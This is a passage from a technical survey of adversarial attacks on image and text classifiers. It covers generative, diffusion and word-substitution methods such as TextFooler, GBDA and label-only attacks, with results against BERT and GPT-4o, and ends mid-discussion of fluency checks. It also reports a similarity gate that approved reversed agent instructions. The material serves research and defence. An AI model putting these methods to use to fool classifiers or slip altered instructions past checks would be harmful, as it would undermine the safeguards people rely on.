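Zhao and colleagues used the same method on text, with a generator trained on sentences. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In one example, a man in jean shorts was grilling in the first sentence and walking his dog in the second. The search changed the answer of TreeLSTM, their most accurate model, to "neutral" by replacing the second sentence with "A man is winning a race". This still seems to contradict the first sentence, so "neutral" was probably wrong, but the replacement is nothing like a paraphrase of the original second sentence.

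More accurate models generally needed larger changes. In a pilot study of 20 sentence pairs, people judged that 81% of the sentences that fooled a weaker model were similar to the originals, compared with 58% of those that fooled TreeLSTM. The search widens its range until it finds an adversarial example, so its success rate is not very informative. The distance it has to search is more informative, and Zhao and colleagues propose using it to compare models. They also acknowledge that larger latent changes can move an example into a different class.

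### Images and text made from scratch

Without an original image, an attacker can't use distance from it to argue that the correct label is unchanged. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dealt with this by asking people. Their generator $g(z,y)$ makes an image of a requested class $y$. For a digit that people should read as $y$ but the victim should read as $t$, they minimised

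$$-\log f\big(t \mid g(z,y)\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(|z_i-z_i^0|-\epsilon,\,0\big) - \lambda_2 \log c\big(y \mid g(z,y)\big).$$

The first term pushes the victim model towards a wrong prediction. The second term keeps the latent vector near a random starting point $z^0$, so that the attack doesn't produce the same image every time. The third term favours images that a second classifier $c$ assigns to the intended class.

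Five workers then labelled each image, and the attack counted as successful only if the majority chose the intended class. All the images in the main test already fooled the victim, so the success rate was the share that most workers assigned to the intended class. It was 86.6% against one certified defence and 88.8% against another. A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a stated size can change the answer on particular images. The proofs still hold because they don't cover newly made images.

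The rates differed greatly between digits. For the digit 1, only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images kept their label, perhaps because a single stroke leaves little room for change. Against Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, 85.2% of images aimed at a chosen wrong label succeeded, while the best public attack within the norm limit had fooled it only 10.4% of the time. Workers comparing the images with real digits could still pick out the generated one 76.8% of the time.

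The second classifier can't replace the human votes because, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out, it may recognise the intended class in an image that doesn't look realistic to people. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) added a margin loss to the GAN's own training. This method also relies on the generated images belonging to the requested class, which the researchers checked separately.

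Labels stayed correct more often when the attack altered the inputs of StyleGAN, a generator that produces detailed photographs. *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019) tested 4,800 images from 12 classes of scenes and objects, collecting three votes on each image's label. The majority chose the correct label for 99.7% of images with changed fine detail and 98.7% of those with changed style. A few of the style changes made the image unrecognisable.

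A generator can also write adversarial text from scratch. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) first trains a generator on ordinary texts from every class. It then continues training the generator against a fixed victim model, with a separate discriminator for each class to keep the new texts close to real ones. The trained generator can produce any number of texts by sampling new latent vectors.

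### Generators trained to transfer

Later image generators are usually designed to fool models the attacker has never seen. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) introduced a generator (CDTP) that can learn from paintings or cartoons and then attack ordinary photographs. Its loss compares the classifier's outputs on the altered and original images. LTP instead maximises the distance between the classifier's internal features for the two images.

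Wang and colleagues included seven generation-based attacks in their February 2026 benchmark. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the average covers all 13 models.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Vision transformer (ViT) | Adversarially trained model | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.6 | 99.8 | 53.5 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| CDTP | 97.1 | 99.2 | 38.3 | 42.1 | 69.6 |
| DSVA | 68.0 | 90.3 | 56.3 | 42.5 | 58.5 |
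| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1 | 90.1 | 18.1 | 41.2 | 52.2 |
| DiffAttack | 92.3 | 51.3 | 30.7 | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| ADA | 71.7 | 89.4 | 18.1 | 38.4 | 44.1 |
| FAP | 87.0 | 68.4 | 16.0 | 41.8 | 42.8 |

LTP's average was nearly double that of the gradient attack with momentum and close to MEF's 77.5%, but well below OPS's 91.2%. A trained generator is therefore competitive and much faster per image, but it isn't the strongest choice for an attacker who has the time and compute for a search.

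GE-AdvGAN edits the gradients used to train an AdvGAN-style generator. It did worse against ResNet-50, the benchmark's default surrogate, than against VGG-16. An attack normally does best against its own surrogate, so this generator may have been trained on a different model. Against the adversarially trained model, none of the seven did much better than the simplest iterated gradient attack.

### Diffusion-based attacks

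A diffusion model makes images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion, which many of these attacks use, does this in a compressed latent space. An encoder turns an image into a latent representation, and a decoder turns that representation back into an image.

Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IDATA*, describe the usual procedure. The attack encodes the image, adds noise up to some step $\tau$, and then adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the noisy latent:

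$$\hat z_\tau = z_\tau + \delta$$

The diffusion model removes the noise, the decoder produces an image, and a surrogate classifier computes the loss. The gradient flows back through all three stages to improve $\delta$. Unlike AdvGAN, the attack repeats this search for every image. The diffusion model needs no new training and mainly keeps the result looking natural.

Storing every denoising step for the gradient takes a lot of memory. IDATA uses reversible steps, so it can recompute earlier states instead of storing them, which reduced peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes. It also restricts $\delta$ to coarse structure, on the theory that different models share coarse structure more than fine texture.

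With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, IDATA produced an average error rate of 62.7% across ten other models, compared with 60.9% for the earlier DiffAttack. The models misclassified 10.6% of the images before any attack, so if IDATA corrected none of those errors, it fooled the models on about 58% of the images they had classified correctly. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the reported average of 43.0% mistakenly includes the surrogate itself. Without it, IDATA's average is 37.6%.

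DiffAttack's results vary widely between studies. Using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and the same type of target network, MobileNet-v2, Wang and colleagues measured 51.3% and Pan and colleagues 77.1%. DiffAttack has no fixed pixel budget, so its settings determine how far it may change the image, and different settings may explain much of the gap.

### Realism against success

*Latent Transfer Attack* (LTA; Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) skips the denoising and directly optimises the latent that goes into Stable Diffusion's decoder. It averages the loss over random resizing and cropping, penalises pixel changes above 16/255, and regularly smooths the latent to remove artefacts. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LTA averaged 89.9% on nine models, including ResNet-50 itself, compared with 51.1% for DiffAttack.

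Eight people then judged whether single images were original or modified:

| Images | Judged original (%) | Average attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.5 | n/a |
| DiffAttack | 57.0 | 51.1 |
| GI-FGSM, a gradient attack | 19.2 | 52.2 |
| LTA | 19.0 | 89.9 |
| P2FA, a feature attack | 11.5 | 83.4 |

DiffAttack's images looked far more natural than LTA's but fooled far fewer models. Turning off LTA's smoothing produced the same trade-off, raising its success rate to 98.2% but making the images look less like the originals. A more realistic attack isn't always less successful, though, since GI-FGSM was about as successful as DiffAttack and much easier to spot.

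LTA's high success rate also depends on exceeding its stated limit of 16/255 per pixel value. Staying within that limit would keep the peak signal-to-noise ratio at or above about 24.05 decibels, but LTA's average was 22.26, which corresponds to a typical change of nearly 20 levels per value. The penalty discourages changes above 16 levels but doesn't prevent them, so LTA has an advantage over attacks that stay within the limit.

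Changes made through a generator can be hard to remove. DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then cleans it with a diffusion model, works well when the perturbation looks like noise. LTA still caused an error rate of 63.9% after DiffPure, while none of the seven other attacks exceeded 35.5%. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to LTA's smooth changes, which follow the shapes in the image and are harder to separate from it.

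None of these realism scores measures whether an image still shows the correct class. Pan and colleagues use LPIPS and the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images. A set can score well on the second measure even if some of its churches have become towers. IDATA gives the diffusion model the name of the correct class, which should help to preserve the label, but this depends on how the model represents that class. Shaar and colleagues' question about whether an image is original or modified doesn't test the label either, because a person may recognise the object in an image they correctly call modified, or see a different object in one they call original. Song and colleagues test the label directly by having people vote on what they see.

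## Searching for word and character edits

Gradient steps work badly on text because a small change to a word's embedding rarely gives another word, and rounding to the nearest word often undoes the step. Suppose the closest neighbour of "perfect" is 0.5 away in embedding space. Any step shorter than 0.25 then rounds back to "perfect" and leaves the text unchanged. A longer step may round to a word that makes no sense in the sentence. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) states that image methods applied directly to text produce meaningless examples, which some researchers tried to repair by rounding to the nearest meaningful word vectors.

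Rounding solves only part of the problem. Image attacks shift nearly every pixel a little, but Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that a reader would notice if an attack replaced every word with a neighbour, however close each neighbour was.

### Scoring every swap with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank real edits instead of to move between them. Replacing a token whose embedding is $e_{\text{old}}$ with one whose embedding is $e_{\text{new}}$ changes the loss by roughly

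$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}})\cdot \nabla_{e} L,$$

where the gradient is taken at the old token's position. If the gradient is (0.5, −1) and two candidates differ from the old embedding by (0.4, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.6), their estimates are 0.1 and 0.7, so the second looks better. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient at every position. As *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes, the exact alternative is a forward pass for every possible swap.

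The estimate assumes that the loss is linear between the two tokens. Tokens can be far apart, so a swap with a high estimate may barely increase the loss. HotFlip therefore recomputes the gradient after each edit and uses beam search, which keeps several of the best edit sequences at each step. With a beam of 10 and five edits, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Running the same search by testing every character at every position of a 200-character text, with a 70-character alphabet, would take about 700,000 forward passes.

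HotFlip was tested mainly on a character-level classifier that sorted news stories into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, but couldn't turn a word into another word in the vocabulary. It fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong topic. When success required 50% confidence, the attack needed to change only 4.18% of the characters on average. In a story about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95% confidence.

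The word-level version did far worse, fooling a film-review classifier on 41 sentences, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly. It could replace a word only with one that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and it made at most two swaps per text. These limits left very few swaps to choose from, so the low success rate is weak evidence about the quality of the gradient estimate.

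HotFlip also gave some evidence that adversarial training works better with actual token edits than with points between tokens in the embedding space. Training the news classifier on HotFlip's edits cut the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on small shifts to the embeddings cut it only to 87.4%.

Each HotFlip search starts from scratch. *White-to-Black* (2019) uses HotFlip's output as training data for a second model, which can then attack without gradients.

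### Optimising probabilities instead of words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, found a way to use ordinary gradient descent. Their attack, GBDA, replaces the text with a table of scores $\Theta$, which has one row per position and one column per token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns row $i$ into probabilities $\pi_i$, and the victim receives the weighted average of the embeddings:

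$$e(\pi_i) = \sum_j (\pi_i)_j\, e(j)$$

If a row gives "perfect" 70% and "flawless" 30%, the victim receives 0.7 of the first embedding plus 0.3 of the second. This average changes smoothly with $\Theta$, so the attack can follow the gradient.

The danger is that the mixture may fool the victim when neither word does. GBDA reduces this risk with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise $g_{ij}$ to the scores and divides by a temperature $T$:

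$$(\tilde\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{ij}+g_{ij})/T\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\Theta_{iv}+g_{iv})/T\big)}$$

At a low temperature, almost all the weight in each draw falls on one token, and the noise decides which. The attack therefore optimises over inputs that are close to real texts. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell_{\text{margin}}\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\,\text{NLL}(\tilde\pi) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\rho(x,\tilde\pi).$$

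The first term is the margin loss from image attacks. The second, the negative log-likelihood, grows as a language model assigns the text a lower probability. The third grows as the tokens' meanings in context move away from the original. After 100 optimisation steps, GBDA draws up to 100 real texts from the final probabilities, stopping when one fools the victim.

GBDA reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 2.5% on AG News, a set of short news stories, and from 93.0% to 3.0% on IMDB, a set of long film reviews. It also works as a transfer attack. Guo and colleagues optimised the probabilities on GPT-2, then tried the samples on BERT, using only BERT's labels. This reduced AG News accuracy to 8.8% with an average of 107 queries, not counting the computation on GPT-2.

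GBDA penalises changes in meaning but doesn't forbid them, so some of its successes are doubtful. In a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, it changed "living desert camel" to "living desert animal" and "no assigned value" to "varying assigned value". Both edits change what the sentence claims, so the original label may no longer be correct. GBDA also can't insert or delete tokens. In addition, the tokens it samples can change when they are converted to text and tokenised again. For example, "jui" and "cy" spell "juicy", which the tokeniser splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and the reported accuracies take it into account.

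### TextFooler, line by line

TextFooler needs no gradients, only the victim's scores. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, describe it as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the correct label's score falls, $I_w = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus w})$. If the deletion changes the label, add the rise in the new label's score.
2. Sort the words by $I_w$ and drop stop words such as "the" and "none".
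3. For the most important word, collect up to 50 synonyms whose embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.7 with it.
4. Keep the synonyms with the same part of speech.
5. Put each one into the sentence, and discard it if a sentence encoder finds the result too different.
6. Query the victim with the rest. If any of them changes the label, choose the one with the highest sentence similarity and stop.
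7. Otherwise keep the synonym that lowers the correct label's score most, and go on to the next word. If no words are left, the attack has failed.

Suppose a classifier rates the review "A charming film with a superb cast" positive with probability 0.95. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Word deleted | Probability of "positive" | Score lost |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.60 | 0.35 |
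| charming | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| cast | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| film | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| a, with, a (each) | 0.95 | 0.00 |

TextFooler starts with "superb". The part-of-speech filter removes "superbly", which leaves "excellent" (0.94), "magnificent" (0.90) and "wondrous" (0.78). None of them changes the label, so the attack keeps "wondrous", which has the lowest score, and moves on to "charming". Replacing it with "delightful" gives 0.80, "cute" 0.44 and "quaint" 0.37. The last two change the label to "negative". TextFooler chooses "cute" because its sentence similarity is 0.91, compared with 0.86 for "quaint", even though "quaint" lowers the score more. The result is "A cute film with a wondrous cast", after 14 queries: one for the original, seven for the deletions and six for the synonyms.

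TextFooler never revisits earlier edits, so it doesn't check whether "quaint" alone would have changed the label, which would make "wondrous" an unnecessary edit. The published description is also unclear about step 5. According to the text, TextFooler compares each candidate with the original sentence, but according to the pseudocode, it compares each candidate with the current, already altered sentence. Under the pseudocode's version, many small changes in meaning could add up without ever failing the test.

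In 2019, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDB from 90.9% to 13.6%. On average, it made 1,134 queries and changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 in a review of average length. If none of its edits corrected a misclassification, it succeeded on 85% of the reviews that BERT had first classified correctly. It also reduced a word-based convolutional network's accuracy from 89.2% to 0.0% by changing only 3.5% of the words. On single-sentence reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. This required changing 16.7% of the words, but that is only three or four in a 20-word sentence. BERT was one of the strongest text classifiers at the time but is no longer close to that, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest.

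### Attacks as interchangeable parts

Each step of TextFooler can be changed without affecting the others. The TextAttack library, by Morris and colleagues, applies this idea to every attack, dividing it into a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. Here are those four parts for six of its attacks.

| Attack | Transformation | Main constraints | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
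| TextFooler | Synonym vectors | Word and sentence similarity, part of speech | Greedy, by word importance |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | Sentence similarity, number of changed words | Greedy, by word importance |
| Genetic attack | Synonym vectors | Word similarity, language model, share of changed words | Genetic algorithm |
| Particle swarm | HowNet dictionary | None beyond the dictionary | Particle swarm |
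| DeepWordBug | Character edits | Edit distance | Greedy, by word importance |
| HotFlip (words) | Gradient-ranked swaps | Word similarity, part of speech, number of changed words | Beam search |

To use TextFooler on a translation system, a researcher only has to write a new goal function, such as one that requires every word of the translation to change. TextAttack's shared code also stores the victim model's outputs for texts it has already processed, which made the genetic attack five times faster. But a library version may differ from the attack in the original paper. For example, TextAttack prevents all its attacks from replacing stop words, whether or not the original did.

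### Where the candidate words come from

**Synonym vectors** provide many candidate replacements for each word, but the candidates are the same in every sentence. An attack might therefore replace the "cast" of a film with a word for throwing.

**Dictionaries** provide fewer but more reliable substitutes. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) note in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* that the thesaurus WordNet has no synonyms for many words, including proper nouns. They instead used HowNet, which describes over 100,000 English and Chinese words with about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes. One word can replace another if they have the same part of speech and at least one sense of each has the same sememes. This gives more candidates than WordNet, though words with the same sememes may not be true synonyms.

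**Masked language models** take the sentence into account when suggesting substitutes. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT's original training task, predicting hidden words, to attack versions of BERT trained as classifiers. It left the target word visible when generating substitutes, because with "cat" hidden in "I like the cat", the model might as easily suggest "dog". A single pass gives candidates for every position.

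A word that fits the sentence can still reverse its meaning, since words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts. For sentiment tasks, BERT-Attack uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. Rare words are also difficult because BERT splits them into pieces, and 50 candidates for each of three pieces give 125,000 combinations to rank.

Li and colleagues compared three attacks on BERT, which had an accuracy of 90.9% on IMDB and 94.2% on AG News before any attack.

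| Attack | IMDB accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries | AG News accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 11.4 | 4.4 | 454 | 10.6 | 15.4 | 213 |
| TextFooler | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Genetic attack | 45.7 | 4.9 | 6,493 | 51.0 | 16.9 | 3,495 |

BERT-Attack and TextFooler search in almost the same way, so the gap in their results probably comes from their candidates and filters. BERT-Attack may have better candidates, but it also has no part-of-speech check, so it can try words that TextFooler would reject. The genetic attack's IMDB figures come from only 50 reviews.

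### Greedy, genetic and swarm search

A greedy search can get stuck when two swaps work only together. Genetic algorithms are meant to avoid this by improving many altered texts at once. Alzantot and colleagues start with 60 copies of the text and change one word in each. To change a word, the attack finds its eight nearest synonyms, keeps the four that fit best according to a language model, and picks the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

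If none of the 60 texts fools the victim, the attack makes a new generation. It keeps the best text and creates the other 59 by combining pairs of parents, favouring parents with a higher probability of the wrong label. Each word in a child comes at random from one of its two parents, and the attack then changes one more word. Two useful swaps found separately can therefore end up in the same text. Each generation takes roughly 300 queries, and the attack runs for up to 20 generations.

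On IMDB reviews, the genetic search fooled a recurrent network 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words. A greedy search using the same word changes succeeded 52% of the time and changed 19%. But the greedy search picked the words to change at random, whereas TextFooler ranks them first, so the comparison shows little about how a genetic search would do against a well-designed greedy one.

Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population, but it moves each text towards good solutions instead of combining pairs of texts. Zang and colleagues start with 60 copies that each differ from the original by one word. Each text then copies some words from its own best version so far and some from the best text in the swarm. A number called the velocity sets the chance of copying each word. Early on, texts copy mostly from their own best version, which spreads out the search, and later they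 copy mostly from the swarm's best. Each text can also change at random, which becomes less likely as it moves further from the original and stops once half its words differ.

The published velocity rule appears to have its signs reversed. As printed, it makes copying a word from the best version less likely at positions where the two texts differ, and copying changes the text only at those positions.

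Particle swarm search with substitutes from HowNet fooled a recurrent network on 100% of the IMDB reviews tested. Like BERT-Attack, this attack changed both the candidate words and the search method, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. *Searching for a Search Method* isolates the effect of the search by holding the candidates and constraints fixed.

### Typos and lookalike letters

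People can easily read "terible", but many models process it poorly. A word-level classifier treats it as an unknown word. A subword tokeniser, as used by BERT and most later language models, splits it into pieces from its vocabulary. "Terrible" is common enough to have its own token, whose embedding reflects its use in thousands of negative sentences. The misspelling might become "ter" and "ible", which also appear in "terrain" and "edible" and carry little of the word's negative meaning.

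Lookalike letters have the same effect without any visible misspelling. The Cyrillic "е" looks like the Latin "e" but has a different character code, so the tokeniser can't match the word to its usual token.

Models that read individual characters are vulnerable too. In Ebrahimi and colleagues' news classifier, changing one letter of "local" to make "loral" moved it closest to "moral" and "coral", and changing "past" to "pas!t" moved it closest to "pasturing" and "pasture". *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) reduced character-based convolutional networks to the level of random guessing by changing five characters.

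Rule-like edits can work nearly as well as gradient-based ones if they target the right words. DeepWordBug finds important words much as TextFooler does, then inserts, deletes, substitutes or swaps characters in them. It reduced the accuracy of the small film-review classifier in Morris and colleagues' tests from 77.3% to 23.5%. Training the classifier on DeepWordBug's examples raised its accuracy under that attack to 44.7% but lowered it on ordinary reviews to 73.2%. The retrained model's accuracy against TextFooler was still only 13.4%.

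*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) targets the tokeniser directly. The attack splits important words into pieces, then uses the Gumbel-softmax to find replacement pieces, with penalties for changing the word's appearance or length.

Character edits are also among the easier edits to undo. A spellchecker can restore many misspelt words, and a table of lookalikes can convert Cyrillic letters back to Latin ones before the text reaches the model. An attack on a system that filters its input this way also has to get past the filter.

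### Attacks that see only the label

If the victim model returns only a label, deleting a word usually reveals nothing, because the label stays the same. Early decision-based text attacks got around this in much the same way as Boundary Attack does for images. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) replaces words at random, at up to 30% of positions, until the label changes. It then restores as many of the original words as it can while keeping the wrong label, and improves the result with a genetic algorithm.

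This can take thousands of queries, so recent work sets strict limits. *PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) allows 100 queries per text. TextFooler would need more than that just to rank the roughly 150 words in an average Yelp review.

PivotAttack starts from the original text and looks for a small group of words $S$ that holds the label in place. It measures this by changing the other words at random and counting how often the label stays the same:

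$$p_S = \Pr\big[f(z) = f(x)\big], \quad z \text{ keeps every word in } S$$

In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the word "great" alone didn't keep the label stable enough, but "great" and "character" together did. To save queries, the attack uses a bandit algorithm that concentrates its tests on the groups whose estimates are hardest to tell apart. It then replaces the words in $S$ with close synonyms. It stops early on texts whose label rarely changes, and rejects results with too many altered words.

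The table gives success rates in per cent after at most 100 queries, alongside the rate of the best of seven rival attacks in each case. Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 are language models, and "zero-shot" means they classified the texts from instructions alone.

| Victim | Yelp: PivotAttack | Yelp: best rival | Short film reviews: PivotAttack | Short film reviews: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 16.8 | 14.5 | 50.6 | 48.3 |
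| BERT | 9.7 | 9.7 | 47.5 | 41.3 |
| DistilBERT | 8.6 | 8.4 | 33.5 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3, zero-shot | 39.8 | 38.6 | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 16.1 | 14.1 | 44.1 | 43.1 |
| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 3.9 | 3.7 | 32.1 | 30.0 |

Most of the gaps are small for samples of 1,000 texts, and on Amazon reviews one rival beat PivotAttack against zero-shot Qwen2.5 by 23.7% to 21.8%. Choosing the words in $S$ at random lowered success against the recurrent network only from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46% on short reviews, so the search for pivot words accounts for a modest part of the result. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5, which had only 1.5 billion parameters, made a much larger difference, cutting PivotAttack's success on Yelp by three quarters.

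Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, return to starting from a heavily altered text. Earlier attacks of this kind fix one position at a time and don't revisit it. LBA instead keeps picking one of the altered positions at random and proposing a new synonym there. It accepts the proposal with a probability based on

$$\pi(x') = A(x')\cdot Q(x',x),$$

where $A$ is higher for positions that have often appeared in successful texts, and $Q$ rewards similarity and fluency. LBA queries the victim only about accepted proposals, so it can discard poor ones for free.

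In the tests, LBA and the label-only methods it was compared with started from the same altered texts, so their success rates were identical. They differed in how many original words they could restore. These are the results against BERT at the smallest budget for each dataset.

| Dataset | Query limit | Success, label-only attacks (%) | Words changed, LBA (%) | Words changed, best label-only rival (%) | Success, TextFooler (%) |
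|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 50 | 90.7 | 14.0 | 21.6 | 13.7 |
| AG News | 100 | 78.0 | 14.3 | 25.4 | 16.1 |
| Yelp | 200 | 97.1 | 8.2 | 17.2 | 32.2 |
| IMDB | 400 | 87.3 | 4.2 | 14.1 | 40.3 |

TextFooler has access to the model's scores but succeeds far less often than LBA, because it runs out of queries while searching outwards from the original text. When it succeeds, it changes fewer words than LBA does.

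LBA's 97.1% success rate on Yelp isn't directly comparable to PivotAttack's 9.7%, because LBA had twice the queries and altered about eight times as large a share of the words in its successful texts. PivotAttack would have rejected many of those texts. When the limit on changes is loose, successes can also include texts whose meaning has changed. Volunteers gave LBA's short reviews the original label only 70.4% of the time.

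LBA succeeded against a small version of GPT-4o on 71.7% of short reviews with 50 queries and on 50.7% of Yelp reviews with 200 queries. In both cases it had to change about a fifth of the words, much more than for BERT.

Language models can also give answers that aren't on the list of labels, such as "happy" when the options include "joy". Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) address this in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* with an attack called TDOA. It collects the victim's answers for 50 texts, groups the texts and answers into three clusters by meaning, and trains a small classifier as a surrogate to predict the cluster. It then replaces words with synonyms to push each text towards the most distant cluster, and tries the best one or five results on the victim.

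| Victim and dataset | Success with one query (%) | Success with five queries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, emotions in tweets | 40.8 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4.1, emotions in tweets | 50.3 | 75.2 |
| GPT-4o, five-point film ratings | 32.0 | 56.1 |
| GPT-4.1, five-point film ratings | 50.8 | 80.7 |

The query counts exclude the 50 queries used to train the surrogate, which matter little to someone attacking thousands of texts. The definition of success is a bigger concern, because any change in the answer counts, even a film review moving from "positive" to "very positive". Five attempts give more chances for such a shift. Having GPT-4o paraphrase each text first cut the one-query success rate on tweets from 40.8% to 21.4% for GPT-4o and from 50.3% to 36.0% for GPT-4.1.

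## Keeping the meaning, grammar and fluency of the text

The success rate of a word-level attack depends heavily on which edits are allowed. With looser limits, an attack fools classifiers more often, but more of the resulting texts have a different meaning or are no longer good English. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the limits into four kinds and illustrates them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning. "Shall I compares thee" breaks the constraint on grammar. Writing "5umm3r's" and mangling "compare" breaks overlap, the limit on how many characters may change. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning and the grammar but breaks non-suspicion, because Shakespeare never used "gonna" and a reader may guess that the line was altered.

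### Meaning, word by word

TextFooler and the genetic attack both check each swap with word vectors that researchers have adjusted to bring synonyms together and push antonyms apart. The test is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way.

In one film review, TextFooler changed "some clever bits" to "some clever smithereens", while a stricter version of the attack changed it to "some clever traits". A higher threshold for the cosine similarity between word vectors could explain the difference. Suppose the vectors are (1, 0) for "bits", (0.8, 0.6) for "smithereens" and (0.92, 0.39) for "traits". (These are invented, and real vectors have many more dimensions.) The cosine similarity with "bits" is 0.8 for "smithereens" and 0.92 for "traits", so a threshold of 0.7 allows both words, while a threshold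 of 0.9 allows only "traits".

Some papers limit the distance between the vectors instead. For vectors of length 1, $\|u-v\|^2 = 2-2\cos(u,v)$, so a minimum cosine of 0.7 is the same as a maximum distance of 0.77, and 0.9 is the same as 0.45. Jin and colleagues give TextFooler's minimum cosine as 0.7, but Morris and colleagues give it as 0.5.

This test ignores the sentence around the word. Jin and colleagues found that their attack turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". Words that are close in general can also differ sharply in a particular phrase. TextFooler changed "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", which turns a complaint into something like praise.

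### Meaning, sentence by sentence

A sentence encoder turns a whole text into one vector, and the attack requires a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered texts. This check rules out some poor synonyms. For example, in a comment on animated faces, TextFooler replaced "expressive" with "affective" when it used the check and with "diction" when it did not.

The sentence-similarity score may mostly reflect how many words have changed. Across their text-classification tests, Jin and colleagues found that the share of altered words explained 94% of the variation in sentence similarity. They took this as a sign that both measures are useful. But a score that follows the share of altered words this closely adds little information about whether the edits were good.

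Small edits that reverse the meaning show most clearly that cosine similarity can fail to reflect a change in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may be available" and the other that it "may very well be available". Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check meant to detect changes in the meaning of an AI agent's instructions. The check approved all 56 instructions with altered meanings, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original. A higher threshold wouldn't fix this, because the altered instructions scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the 15 faithful rewrites between 0.87 and 0.99. The test sets were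 small and came from a single project. Some other encoders were much better at telling reversals from paraphrases when both had the same word overlap with the original, but even they had no single threshold that worked well.

Learned similarity scores have a similar weakness. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry in a contest to fool text classifiers. The contest used a model called BLEURT to score how well each example preserved the original meaning. One example from the entry changed a professional athlete into a professional maid. Human scorers found that only 11% of the entry's examples preserved the meaning, far fewer than the BLEURT scores suggested.

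### Grammar and fluency

The grammar test that takes the least compute requires the new word to have the same part of speech as the old one. It lets through the wrong tense or number, since "know" and "knew" are both verbs. It also fails when a word can be two parts of speech. Jin and colleagues blame this for "A man with headphones is motorcycle", where the attack replaced "biking" with "motorcycle".

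Morris and colleagues checked whole sentences with LanguageTool, a grammar checker that combines thousands of handwritten rules with statistics on unusual word sequences. It found more errors after the attack than before in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of the genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. In 3,115 attacked texts, it found 294 cases of "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", compared with 20 in the originals.

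Language models offer a test of fluency. A model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity summarises these probabilities over a text of $n$ words or tokens:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

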